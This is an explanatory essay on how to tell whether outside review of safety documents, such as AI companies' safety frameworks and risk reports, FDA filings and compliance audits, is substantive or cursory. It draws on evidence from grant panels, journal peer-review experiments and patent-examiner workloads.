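# Substantive and Cursory Review of Safety Documents by Outside Reviewers and Regulators

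## What makes a review substantive, and how can an outsider tell?

Companies whose work could cause serious harm often have to explain in writing why they believe it is safe. Drug makers do this when they want to sell a new medicine, and since 2023 developers of artificial intelligence have done it for their most capable models. A safety document is any document that argues or records that an activity is acceptably safe. An outside reviewer is a person or body that assesses the document without working for its author, usually a regulator, an accounting firm, a panel of scientists or a research group. Authors tend to judge their own work leniently and the public mostly cannot check it, so it matters a good deal how closely the reviewer reads, but outsiders can see very little of that reading.

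### The documents and what happens to them

In AI, the first such document is usually the safety framework, a company's published rules for identifying and responding to severe risks from its AI models. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) lists four usual parts: how a model could lead to catastrophe, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards go with which level of capability, and who makes sure the company follows the framework. The definition in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also requires a justification of why these practices keep risk acceptable, which is the part a reviewer can argue with. By November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, over half of them that year.

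A safety case is narrower. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The form comes from older safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes its spread to cars that rely on machine learning, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Safety cases can be long because they may analyse each component and the whole system.

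A risk report is an AI company's written assessment of the risks its current models pose. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits the company to producing one every three to six months. Each report must cover how the models might do harm, the test results and the safeguards in place, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

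Outside review of safety documents varies more than the word "review" suggests. In the United States, a new drug can't be sold until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, part of the government's online code of federal regulations (eCFR), first gives the agency up to 60 days to decide whether it can file an application. The FDA may refuse if a form is incomplete or an English translation is missing. Filing means only that the application is "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review". The substantive review comes afterwards.

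Elsewhere, a company only has to submit its safety document. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that AI developers can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, and they write a report on each model before putting it on the market. The company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable and whether to go ahead, and it does not have to wait for an official to review what it submitted.

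A compliance audit compares what a company does with a rule written by a legislature or by the company itself. An expert panel gives advice that the decision-maker can ignore. The FDA, for example, can refer an unresolved scientific dispute to a standing advisory committee, which only makes recommendations. Similarly, outside reviewers comment on Anthropic's risk reports, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy) make the final decision.

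### Complete, followed, sound

Reviewers may assess whether a safety document is complete, whether the company follows it, or whether its argument is sound. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another, and companies have little reason to correct them.

The FDA's filing step checks only for completeness, which is fine because a fuller examination follows. A completeness check becomes a problem when no further examination follows and the public treats a receipt as an endorsement. Compliance is easier than completeness to mistake for soundness. The European Commission's chapter separates compliance from soundness when it tells companies how to assess their own frameworks. "Adherence" concerns whether the company did what the framework says, and "adequacy" concerns whether the measures in it suit the risks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* assigns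 the two assessments to different people, with independent experts judging whether a framework would work and auditors checking whether the company has put it into practice. Anthropic commissions a third-party review roughly once a year that, according to its policy, "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Its external reviews of risk reports instead cover whether a report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is.

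A company can therefore pass a compliance audit with a framework that would not stop a disaster, or neglect a framework that is excellent. Such neglect is plausible, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

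Soundness is the hardest of the three to judge, because honest reviewers can disagree about whether an argument holds in a way they could not about whether a form is missing. The grading rubric has experts mark frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. It acknowledges that several of these, such as robustness, are hard to measure objectively, that few people have the expertise to apply them, and that graders may reach different marks.

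A substantive review tests a document's evidence and reasoning and could change the decision. A cursory review checks little more than whether the required material is present and in the right form, so it would probably miss a serious fault. Many reviews fall in between. For example, a panel may examine an argument carefully but send its findings to a manager who has already fixed the release date. Its review could not change the decision unless publication or embarrassment gave the findings some force. A review can also check compliance thoroughly without assessing soundness.

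### A proposal for compliance reviews

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, work out how an outsider could check whether an AI company follows its own framework. They do not address whether the framework is any good. Their starting point is that the staff who carry out the framework know whether the company follows it, while customers, governments, and even the board and much of the workforce have to take it on trust.

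Before anyone can test compliance, somebody has to turn loose promises into things a reviewer can observe. Suppose a framework promises that a safety case will stay accurate after the model's release. Homewood and colleagues break this promise into "controls", including two staff members assigned to monitor the case, a quarterly review of possible threats, and a meeting after each release. The reviewer picks controls at random and checks whether each one exists. The controls are much easier to check than the original promise, but a company could have every control in place and still have an inaccurate safety case. If a commitment is left vague enough, almost any conduct fits it, and Homewood and colleagues warn that a review of such commitments may turn into box-ticking.

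The proposed options range from minimalist to comprehensive. In the minimalist version, one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) compares high-level material, such as organisation charts and board minutes, with the framework's wording at whatever time suits the company. The company then announces that a review took place, but does not delay any release to wait for the result. In the comprehensive version, specialists join the accountants every year to interview staff and examine internal reports, logs and the models themselves. The company publishes a summary and does not take certain actions until it complies in key areas.

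A company would describe either one in a press release as a third-party compliance review. The minimalist one is close to cursory by the definition above, and the authors acknowledge that high-level sources give only limited assurance of compliance. They defend it as something a company could manage on a first attempt. That is fair, but an outsider who hears only that "a review took place" learns almost nothing. Their evidence that reviews help comes from research on auditing in other fields, and how far it applies to AI developers is an open question.

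The label "audit" doesn't show how substantive a review is either, because sources define it differently. Homewood and colleagues use it mostly for checks against legal duties, which tend to be more formal and give more assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information, whether or not it is legally required.

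### Signs an outsider can look for

The hours spent on a review are the easiest thing to count, but they are weak evidence that it was substantive. A reviewer who gave forty hours to a 400-page safety case had six minutes a page, which may be enough for an introduction but not for a page of test results. Fees typically rise with the time spent, so a long review may be more expensive without being more thorough, and a specialist who knows where such arguments tend to fail may find the fatal gap in a morning. Calendar time is even weaker evidence. The FDA's first review cycle lasts 180 days, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

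Looking for evidence outside the document is a stronger sign of a substantive review, because careful reading alone can't reveal what the author left out. Homewood and colleagues sort this evidence into four layers. Structural sources show how a company means to govern itself, and procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show how it turns those intentions into routines. Operational sources, such as interviews and walkthroughs, show what staff do on an ordinary day. Technical sources include test results, system logs and the reviewer's own experiments on the model. An embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside a company with continuing access to its staff and systems, can in principle reach all four.

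Reviewers may not use all the access they are formally granted, however, and people behave differently when they know a reviewer is coming. Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or breaching their confidentiality agreements. They may move awkward conversations to channels that leave no record, or improve their habits only for the visit. Companies also have a legitimate security reason to limit access. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020 that arose through third parties.

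A list of faults suggests that a reviewer did some work, but outsiders cannot tell how thorough the review was without knowing how many faults there were to find. They need the detection rate, the share of real or planted faults that a reviewer reports, and they rarely have it unless researchers planted the faults themselves. Severity also matters. The FDA's rules distinguish deficiencies that an applicant can easily correct from major scientific issues, and finding one major issue matters more than finding any number of mislabelled tables. A review may also report no faults because the document is very good.

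Changes made in response to a review are stronger evidence that it was substantive, because they show that the review could have an effect. The kind of change still matters, since a company can answer an objection by softening a sentence, which improves the document but leaves the system unchanged. An absence of visible changes doesn't necessarily mean the review was cursory, because much correction happens early and in private, and there may be little left to fix by the time of the official verdict. FDA reviewers, for example, must promptly tell applicants about easily correctable deficiencies so that applicants can amend the file before the review period ends. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies run an internal review first and fix any problems found.

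When reviewers publish their reasons, third parties can check the review. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has published its reviews of some companies' risk reports. It matters a great deal whether the company can stop the reviewer from publishing or can only remove specified confidential details. Anthropic's policy requires external reviewers to protect confidential information but otherwise leaves them free to publish, including on the company's conduct during the review. A published review can still be just a fluent restatement of the company's case. Confidential reviews are not necessarily lax, either. The World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps the results of its power plant reviews confidential, and staff may talk more openly when nothing will be published.

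The best single piece of evidence an outsider could ask for is probably a serious fault that nobody could have found from the document alone, together with a resulting change to the activity. A cursory review would be unlikely to produce this evidence, but a substantive review of a sound document would not produce it either, so its absence proves much less than its presence.

### Why approval rates prove little

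When these signs are missing, people fall back on the approval rate, the share of submitted documents that reviewers pass. But a high approval rate alone, even 96%, doesn't show that a body's reviews are cursory.

Suppose 20 of 100 documents have serious flaws, and reviewers never reject a sound one. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the flawed documents rejects 18 and approves 82, of which 2 (2.4%) are flawed. A reviewer who skims and catches 20% rejects 4 and approves 96, of which 16 (16.7%) are flawed. The skimmer's approval rate is only 14 points higher, but a document the skimmer approves is about seven times as likely to be flawed.

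Here the worse reviewer does have the higher approval rate, but only because both reviewers received the same documents. If p is the share of documents that are flawed and d is the detection rate, the approval rate is 1 − pd. An outsider who sees only the approval rate can calculate pd, but not p or d separately. The important quantity is the share of approved documents that are flawed, p(1 − d) / (1 − pd), which can vary widely at the same approval rate.

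The quality of the documents submitted may also depend on the reviewer. Authors who expect a careful review have reason to fix their documents first, or not to submit the weak ones. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they anticipated an audit. If a reputation for care reduced the share of flawed documents from 20% to 4.4%, the careful reviewer would also approve 96%.

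| Reviewer | Flawed among submitted | Detection rate | Approval rate | Flawed among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20% | 90% | 82% | 2.4% |
| Skimming | 20% | 20% | 96% | 16.7% |
| Careful, with authors who expect scrutiny | 4.4% | 90% | 96% | 0.5% |

The effect on authors is plausible, but it deserves only limited weight. Authors who expect scrutiny may also learn to write documents that merely look better, and a defender of any lax reviewer can claim that the good work happened before submission. A back-check, in which someone else independently examines a sample of cases to test the first reviewer's accuracy, would settle the matter. A competent back-check would find around 17 bad documents among 100 that the skimmer approved, but most likely one or none among 100 approved by the careful reviewer with well-prepared authors.

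A low approval rate is not reliable evidence of careful review either. A reviewer who rejected 18 of every 100 documents at random would match the careful reviewer's 82% approval rate, but a fifth of the approved documents would still be flawed. Withdrawals can also make a careful reviewer's approval rate look too high. An applicant for a US drug approval may withdraw at any time before the decision and submit again later. If applicants withdrew all 18 documents that the careful reviewer caught, the final decisions would be 82 approvals out of 82.

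### Why a sensible reviewer may skim

A competent, honest reviewer can still have good reason to stop reading early. In an invented example, one more day on a document costs the reviewer 500 in lost fees or other work left undone. One document in ten contains a serious fault, and for those documents the extra day raises the chance of finding it by 20 percentage points. Somebody traces a missed fault back to the reviewer 5% of the time, and the penalty is then 50,000.

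In 2% of cases (10% times 20%), the extra day catches a fault that the reviewer would otherwise have missed. This saves the reviewer an expected 50 (2% of 5% of 50,000), but the day costs 500, so the reviewer skips it. If an undetected fault would cost society 10 million, the day is worth 2% of that to society, or 200,000. Even if only one missed fault in a hundred led to that loss, the day would be worth 2,000, four times its cost.

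Asking reviewers to be more suspicious would not easily close the gap. Even if every document contained a fault, the day would be worth exactly 500 to this reviewer, who would only break even. Tracing more misses or raising the penalty would do more. The day pays for itself if somebody traces half of all misses, or if the penalty rises to 500,000. With the other figures unchanged, a reward of 22,500 per fault found would also be enough.

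Real reviewers are less calculating than the one in the invented case. Many take pride in their work, and some enjoy finding flaws in an argument. A reputation for care is also worth money because, as Homewood and colleagues point out, firms tend to seek out auditors with good reputations. They also observe that auditors want to keep large clients, which can make their findings more generous. The invented case leaves out what a reviewer may lose by delivering bad news, and it holds the share of faulty documents fixed. If scrutiny leads authors to clean up their documents, so that only 4.4% contain a fault, the extra day is worth about 22 to the reviewer instead of 50.

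## How carefully do grant panels and journal reviewers read?

Outsiders rarely know what share of faults a reviewer catches, but scientific peer review is a partial exception. Journals and research funders use thousands of reviewers for roughly the same job, and some have let researchers plant faults in papers or give the same paper to two separate committees. The reviewers are scientists who assess other people's work alongside doing their own research, and their mistakes usually waste time or money rather than endanger lives. Their task still resembles that of an expert who reviews a safety document, since both judge a technical argument whose author wants approval.

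### How a grant panel reaches a score

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds health research for the US government, describes its two-stage review of grant applications in *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). NIH sends each application to a panel of scientists and assigns at least three of them to write critiques. Before the panel meets, these reviewers score the application's likely overall impact from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then generally discusses only the applications with preliminary scores in the better half. After each discussion, every panel member votes, including those not assigned to the application, and NIH averages the votes.

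The University of Arizona tells its researchers that NIH multiplies the average score by ten and calculates a percentile, roughly the percentage of applications to the same panel over the past year that scored better. In the second stage, an advisory council of scientists and members of the public considers the results. NIH staff weigh the results against the agency's priorities and propose which projects to fund.

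Most of the people who vote on an application may not have read it closely. According to one copy of NIAID's *First-Level Peer Review*, guidance from NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases, panel members not assigned to an application ask questions and skim it during the discussion. On a panel of 20 with three assigned reviewers, 17 votes would come from unassigned members, who would be voting partly on how convincing the three reviewers sounded. Another copy of *First-Level Peer Review* explains that when a panel decides which applications not to discuss, it starts with those that have the worst preliminary scores. Any member without a conflict of interest can have an application discussed anyway, but that member has to know enough about it to want to.

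NIH has recently cut back on panel discussion because it has too many applications. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) counts more than 35,000 under review for the councils that meet in January 2027, with more still to come. The previous record was 33,640. Most panels will discuss 30–35% of their applications instead of about half. The middle third will not be discussed but can still be funded, so a project may win a grant based on three critiques and a vote. NIH will also replace the paragraphs that summarise each discussion with a sentence on how far the panel agreed and a list of the main points behind the score. Applicants and council members will then have less evidence of how thorough the discussion was.

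### Hours and minutes

Nearly all the evidence on how long reviewers spend is self-reported. In *Surveys of current status in biomedical science grant review*, 15% of 258 reviewers reported spending three hours or less per proposal, including any panel meeting, 30% reported four to six hours, and 10% reported more than 24 hours. Only 7% had protected time for reviewing, and 28% always did it outside working hours. Like the invented reviewer in the previous section, many of these people do any extra reading in their own time, often in the evening or on a weekend.

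Applicants spend far more time on a grant application than its reviewers do. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, cite a study of the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme in which applicants spent 27 days on a single-stage application and all of its reviewers together spent about four to six. They also ran their own survey, covering two British funders, and estimate that applying for and awarding a grant costs 13% of its value. Applicants bear 89% of this, which leaves about 1.4% of the grant's value for reviewers, panels and the funder's administration combined. Only 11% of the people they contacted replied, so their estimates are rough.

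Journal reviewers report similar hours. *A billion-dollar donation* collects three surveys, with typical answers of 5, 6 and 8.5 hours per paper, and warns that people tend to overestimate how long they work. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports lower figures from a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, where reviewers averaged 117 minutes per paper if they had received training and 109 minutes if they had not. The surveys and the trial involved different papers and reviewers, so the gap doesn't prove that reviewers exaggerate. Most of these figures date from before reviewers could ask an AI system to draft the report.

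Panels discuss each application for 10 to 15 minutes, according to NIAID's guidance, or less if they agree that it has a fatal flaw. *Teleconference versus Face-to-Face Scientific Peer Review of Grant Application* reports yearly averages of 19 to 29 minutes for panels outside NIH between 2009 and 2012. Panels that met in person in 2009 had 28 applications on average and spent 23 minutes on each. The next year, in-person panels had 18 and spent 29 minutes on each. The paper also reports that face-to-face panels in general tended to spend longer on each application when they had fewer to review, but it found little or no sign of this in panels that met by telephone. Workload is a plausible explanation for the difference between the two in-person years, although comparing only two years can't rule out others.

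It is unclear whether longer discussion would change many decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. The assigned reviewers may have mostly judged the proposals correctly beforehand, or colleagues who had only skimmed the application may not have known enough to challenge them.

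### Planted faults

Time spent is weak evidence of care, so experiments that count missed faults are more useful. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee and colleagues, 1998) reports one such experiment. The researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The groups of reviewers differed in whether they saw the authors' names, had to sign their reports, and knew they were in a study. The 221 reviewers who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, and no group did significantly better than another.

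The odds of recommending rejection were about half as high for reviewers who could not see the authors' names as for those who could, although both groups noticed about the same number of weaknesses. Something other than the number of weaknesses must have affected the recommendations. An editor who saw only the recommendations could easily have concluded that one group had read more critically.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third,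 or 29% to 33%. Training made little difference to the detection rate.

These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a scientist says they were an unwitting subject of one such *BMJ* test. The scientist told the journal that the paper could probably never be published, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. A scorer would have counted three faults out of eight, although the report gave the journal all it needed to make the right decision.

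Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported fewer errors than those who did, which early stopping can't explain. The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that can make the groups different before treatment begins. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Some of the others may have noticed the flaw and thought it forgivable, but most of them probably missed it, which would make their reviews close to cursory, however long they took.

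Journals and funders use several reviewers partly because one may catch what another misses. If each of three reviewers had a 30% chance of finding any given fault, and their misses were independent, together they would find 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, of the faults. But some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each of three easy faults and a 10% chance of finding each of six hard ones. A single reviewer still finds 2.7 of the nine on average. Three reviewers find only about half of the nine, including nearly all the easy faults but just 1.6 of the hard ones, because the extra reviewers mostly find the same easy faults again.

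Planted faults are artificial, and the researcher who inserts them also decides which are major. Studies of real papers avoid this problem, though someone still has to establish what the faults were. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites one in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Many of these were probably minor omissions that a busy reviewer would sensibly ignore, so this rate is not directly comparable with those from the *BMJ* experiments. Still, it suggests that the low rates in those experiments were not just a product of their design.

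In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon submitted a deliberately flawed paper to a large number of open-access journals, which let anyone read their papers for free and often charge the authors instead. Many accepted it. The test does not show that open-access journals are worse than subscription journals, because Bohannon did not send the paper to a comparison group of subscription journals. It also does not measure how often reviewers detect flaws, because an editor can accept a paper that no reviewer has read or ignore a reviewer who objects.

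### Two committees, one paper

Another way to test reviewers is to have two groups judge the same work independently. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has done this twice. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes how the organisers of the 2014 conference randomly divided the reviewers into two committees and put 170 of the 1,678 submissions through the full review process in both. Authors knew their papers were being reviewed twice because they had to answer both sets of reviews, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee chose to accept it.

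The 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that one committee accepted 206 of them and the other accepted 195. They disagreed on 23.0% of the papers. If both had accepted papers at random at their average rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on about 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The results were consistent with those from 2014, although the 2014 sample was too small for a precise comparison.

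The 23% disagreement rate understates how much the committees differed over which papers to accept, because most of their agreement was about papers that both rejected. The figures imply that both committees accepted only about 99 of the same papers, so each rejected roughly half of what the other accepted.

Grant reviewers also agree more about weak work than about strong work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of the weaker cases but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. The scale partly explains this gap, since "fundable" covered only scores from 1.0 to 1.9 while "unfundable" covered 2.0 to 5.0, leaving much less room for two scores to both fall in the fundable range.

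In 2018, Pier and colleagues reported low agreement among experienced NIH reviewers who had assessed the same applications in mock panels. In a much larger study published in September 2026, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues analysed 89,284 of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than from who reviewed them. For a single review, this share was between 18% and 29%.

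Averaging several reviews gives a more reliable score because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The Norwegian funders used around three to five reviewers per application, and the averages had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Reaching 0.75, which researchers commonly call "good", would take 8 reviewers per application at the funder with the most reliable reviews and about 14 at the one with the least reliable, more than most funders could find.

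Even careful reviewers may disagree over whether a risky idea is worth the money, or whether a weak method matters more than an important question, and rereading would not settle it. The Norwegian data give some support to the view that such differences in judgment, rather than careless reading, mainly explain the disagreement. Reviewers whom funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they saw more to argue about. Reviewers in roles that called for a more thorough assessment disagreed only about 6% less. If haste were the main cause, thorough reading should have made more difference, although nobody measured how long these reviewers spent.

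Hesselberg and colleagues also found that lasting differences between individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so a few careless or eccentric reviewers probably don't cause most of it. Nearly all reviewers could still be reading hastily, because a shared habit would not show up as a difference between them. As the researchers acknowledge, their measure also can't separate justified disagreement from unjustified disagreement.

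Agreement between reviewers is also a poor sign of care. Reviewers who all skim the abstract and check where the applicant works may agree closely. A panel that gives every application a 5 agrees perfectly but doesn't help the funder choose among them. Scores at the Foundation Dam, one of the four funders, were bunched so closely together that it had both the smallest average disagreement and the lowest reliability for a single review. Panel discussion can also bring scores closer because members defer to a senior colleague, even if no one has learned more about the application.

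### Do better scores lead to better research?

If panels read well, we might expect the projects they score highly to achieve more. Li and Agha tested this in 2015 on more than 130,000 grants that NIH had funded. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports their finding that grants with a score one standard deviation worse than the average funded grant's tended to earn 15% fewer citations. They also led to 14% fewer follow-up patents, and the number of high-impact publications was 19% lower. On this evidence, the scores help predict what a project will produce.

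Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants in these data with a percentile of 20 or better, because funders now often have to choose among applications this good. Within this range, scores barely distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones. By the usual measure, a productive grant had a 0.54 chance of having a better score than a less productive one, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. This result fits two older studies that *Research Funding* cites in its case for awarding some grants by lottery. One covered more than 400 renewal applications at one NIH institute, and the other covered 1,492 grants at another.

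Both findings can be true, because panels may be able to tell an excellent application from a mediocre one without being able to rank the good ones. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests something similar, that scores identify the top 2% and the underperformers but carry almost no information between 2% and 20%. Even the success at the top may not be due to good judgement. Famous scientists tend to attract both high scores and citations, so a panel that simply favoured them would appear to have chosen well.

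Narrowing the range of scores also mathematically weakens their correlation with later results. Suppose that scores and later results had a correlation of 0.5 across all applications, and that both followed a bell curve. Among the fifth of applications with the best scores, the correlation would be only about 0.26. A panel could therefore be fairly good at ranking all the applications but look poor in a study of only the funded ones.

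The data can't show how well panels sort all applications, because they cover only projects that NIH funded. Most rejected projects either never happen or happen later with other funding and a changed plan, so nobody can observe what they would have achieved with the grant. Li and Agha's sample did include grants that won funding despite weaker scores, but someone at NIH presumably saw a reason to make those exceptions, so they are a poor guide to the applications that NIH turned down.

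This dispute now affects policy. In August 2026 NIH proposed to stop releasing final scores and percentiles, partly because scores distinguish imperfectly between applications. Panels would still vote, but applicants and officials would learn only whether an application was "most competitive" (the top 25%), "competitive" (the next 25%) or "not discussed". The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected on 5 October that scores may not separate two closely ranked applications but can still separate the top of a group from the bottom. It also fears that the public could no longer tell when officials depart from the panel's judgement. The reanalysis supports NIH on small differences in score, but the "most competitive" category would also hide which applications are in the top 2%, where, on the reading above, scores may be most informative. The society's point about accountability holds regardless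 of how well the scores predict.

A reviewer could examine every page of a proposal and still fail to predict whether the project will attract citations, because citations depend on luck and on what other laboratories do. A poor correlation between review scores and citations is therefore much weaker evidence of cursory review than a reviewer's failure to notice a fault in a trial's randomisation.

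### What carries over to safety documents

The planted-fault results are the most relevant to safety documents. Qualified reviewers with a complete paper found between a quarter and a third of its major faults. A safety case may be hundreds of pages long and rest on tests that the reviewer cannot rerun, which would tend to lower the rate. But a full-time official who can demand more data may do better than a volunteer reviewing in their spare time. The 30% detection rate may therefore not apply to safety reviewers, but an expert's failure to object is still weak evidence that a document has no serious fault.

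Reviewers of safety documents may also miss the kinds of fault that journal reviewers missed. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are particularly likely to overlook errors concerning a study's context. The tests in a safety document can be competently run and clearly reported but bear little resemblance to how people will use the system. A reviewer who checks each table against the text will not notice this.

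Averaging scores suits a funder ranking applications, but it is unsuitable for safety documents because it can hide a serious objection. If 19 members of an NIH panel score an application 2 and one member who has spotted a fatal flaw scores it 9, the average is 2.35, which is still a good score. With a safety document, the lone objector may be the only person who has understood the problem. Discussion helps if that person speaks up and the others listen, but a decision-maker should see the objection and the author's answer to it, whatever the average.

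A safety review needs at least one person to find the fault, so the 8 to 14 reviewers that a Norwegian funder would need for a stable average are not a target for it. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of spotting the fault, seven reviewers give a better than 90% chance that someone will. If the fault is harder to spot and each has a 10% chance, it takes 22 reviewers to pass 90%. It would usually be cheaper to find a reviewer who knows where to look.

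Grant panels and conferences also have limited places, so they must choose among applications of similar quality, and reviewers almost inevitably disagree about which to accept. Safety reviewers don't have this problem because they have no quota and can pass every document or none, but they can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

Safety reviewers also learn less from results than funders, who can at least count the papers from the projects they supported. If a faulty safety document leaves a 1% chance of an accident each year, there is a 90% chance that nothing will happen for a decade, and the reviewer who passed it will look as good as one who read it properly. When a reviewer blocks a system, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm, just as nobody sees what an unfunded project would have achieved. Instead of waiting for accidents, a regulator could plant faults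 in a few documents and learn within weeks how often its reviewers catch them.

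## What do workloads and deadlines do to government reviewers?

Government reviewers do the job full-time, unlike a journal's volunteers, but they have less control over their time. Their agency decides how many cases each must finish, and a legislature or president may set the agency's deadlines.

### Patent examiners and their hours

The best measurements of how workloads and deadlines affect government reviewers come from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which sets an expected number of hours per application and records every decision. Examiners must search earlier patents and publications to check that an invention is new and not an obvious step from what already existed. According to a statement to a US Senate subcommittee (Wasserman 2019, *Testimony of Melissa F. Wasserman*), they spend an average of 19 hours reading an application, searching, writing any rejection and answering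 the applicant's arguments.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, compared examiners with their own earlier selves, because rushed and unrushed examiners may also differ in skill, temperament or field. Each promotion on the government pay scale cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10–15%, so an examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half the time of one at GS-7. The researchers followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million decisions between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors assign applications within a field more or less at random, so promoted examiners were not simply getting easier ones.

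| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with GS-7 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 |
| GS-13, with power to sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 |

The office as a whole granted 68% of applications, so a rise of 18.6 points is large. Some of the rise may come from experience rather than lost time. When Frakes and Wasserman estimated the effect of experience separately, about 10 points of the rise remained.

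Grant rates jumped when examiners were promoted, then eventually drifted down while they stayed at the same grade. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that examiners simply grow more lenient over their careers. From their ninth year at GS-14, examiners' grant rate was more than five percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. Higher pay alone can't explain the jumps either, because examiners also get raises within a grade without losing any review time.

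To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents, which takes longer than other kinds of rejection. Obviousness accounted for an average of 45% of all rejections, but its share fell by 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. The share of prior art that the examiner rather than the applicant supplied also fell by 5 points, but by only 2 after controlling for experience, and this measure covers only granted patents. The evidence that hurried examiners search less is therefore weaker than the evidence that they grant more patents.

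Whether the extra grants do harm depends on the quality of the extra patents. Frakes and Wasserman tested this using US patents whose inventors had also applied to the European and Japanese offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both offices than those granted at GS-7 (about 37% versus 44%). These figures are averages over all the patents granted at each level, so the extra ones must be a good deal worse. If examiners would grant about 54% of applications with GS-7 hours and 73% with GS-14 hours, only about 17% of the extra patents could have succeeded at both foreign offices. This rough calculation assumes that inventions with foreign applications resemble the rest.

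The most serious rival explanation is weaker supervision. GS-14 examiners sign off decisions alone, and supervisors may informally check less even before examiners reach that grade, so examiners might grant more because their work gets less scrutiny. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at early promotions, where the formal checks stayed the same, and that the drop in rejections was concentrated in the kind that takes the most time. They admit they can't fully rule out the supervision explanation. Examiners scrutinised applications less under either explanation, but giving them more hours would fix the problem only if the cause was lack of time.

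US patent law partly explains why the mistakes lean towards approval. It presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding and writing up a good reason to refuse has to grant it. Examiners need almost no justification to issue a notice of allowance. If reviewers had to justify approvals instead of refusals, too little time might lead to more refusals or longer delays.

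### Would more time pay for itself?

An agency could reasonably choose to let some mistakes through. In 2001 the law professor Mark Lemley argued that the patent office was "rationally ignorant". Few patents ever earn or cost anyone much money, so he thought it cheaper to let the courts examine those few closely than to examine every application thoroughly. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced several numbers he had had to guess with estimates and concluded that more thorough examination would be cheaper.

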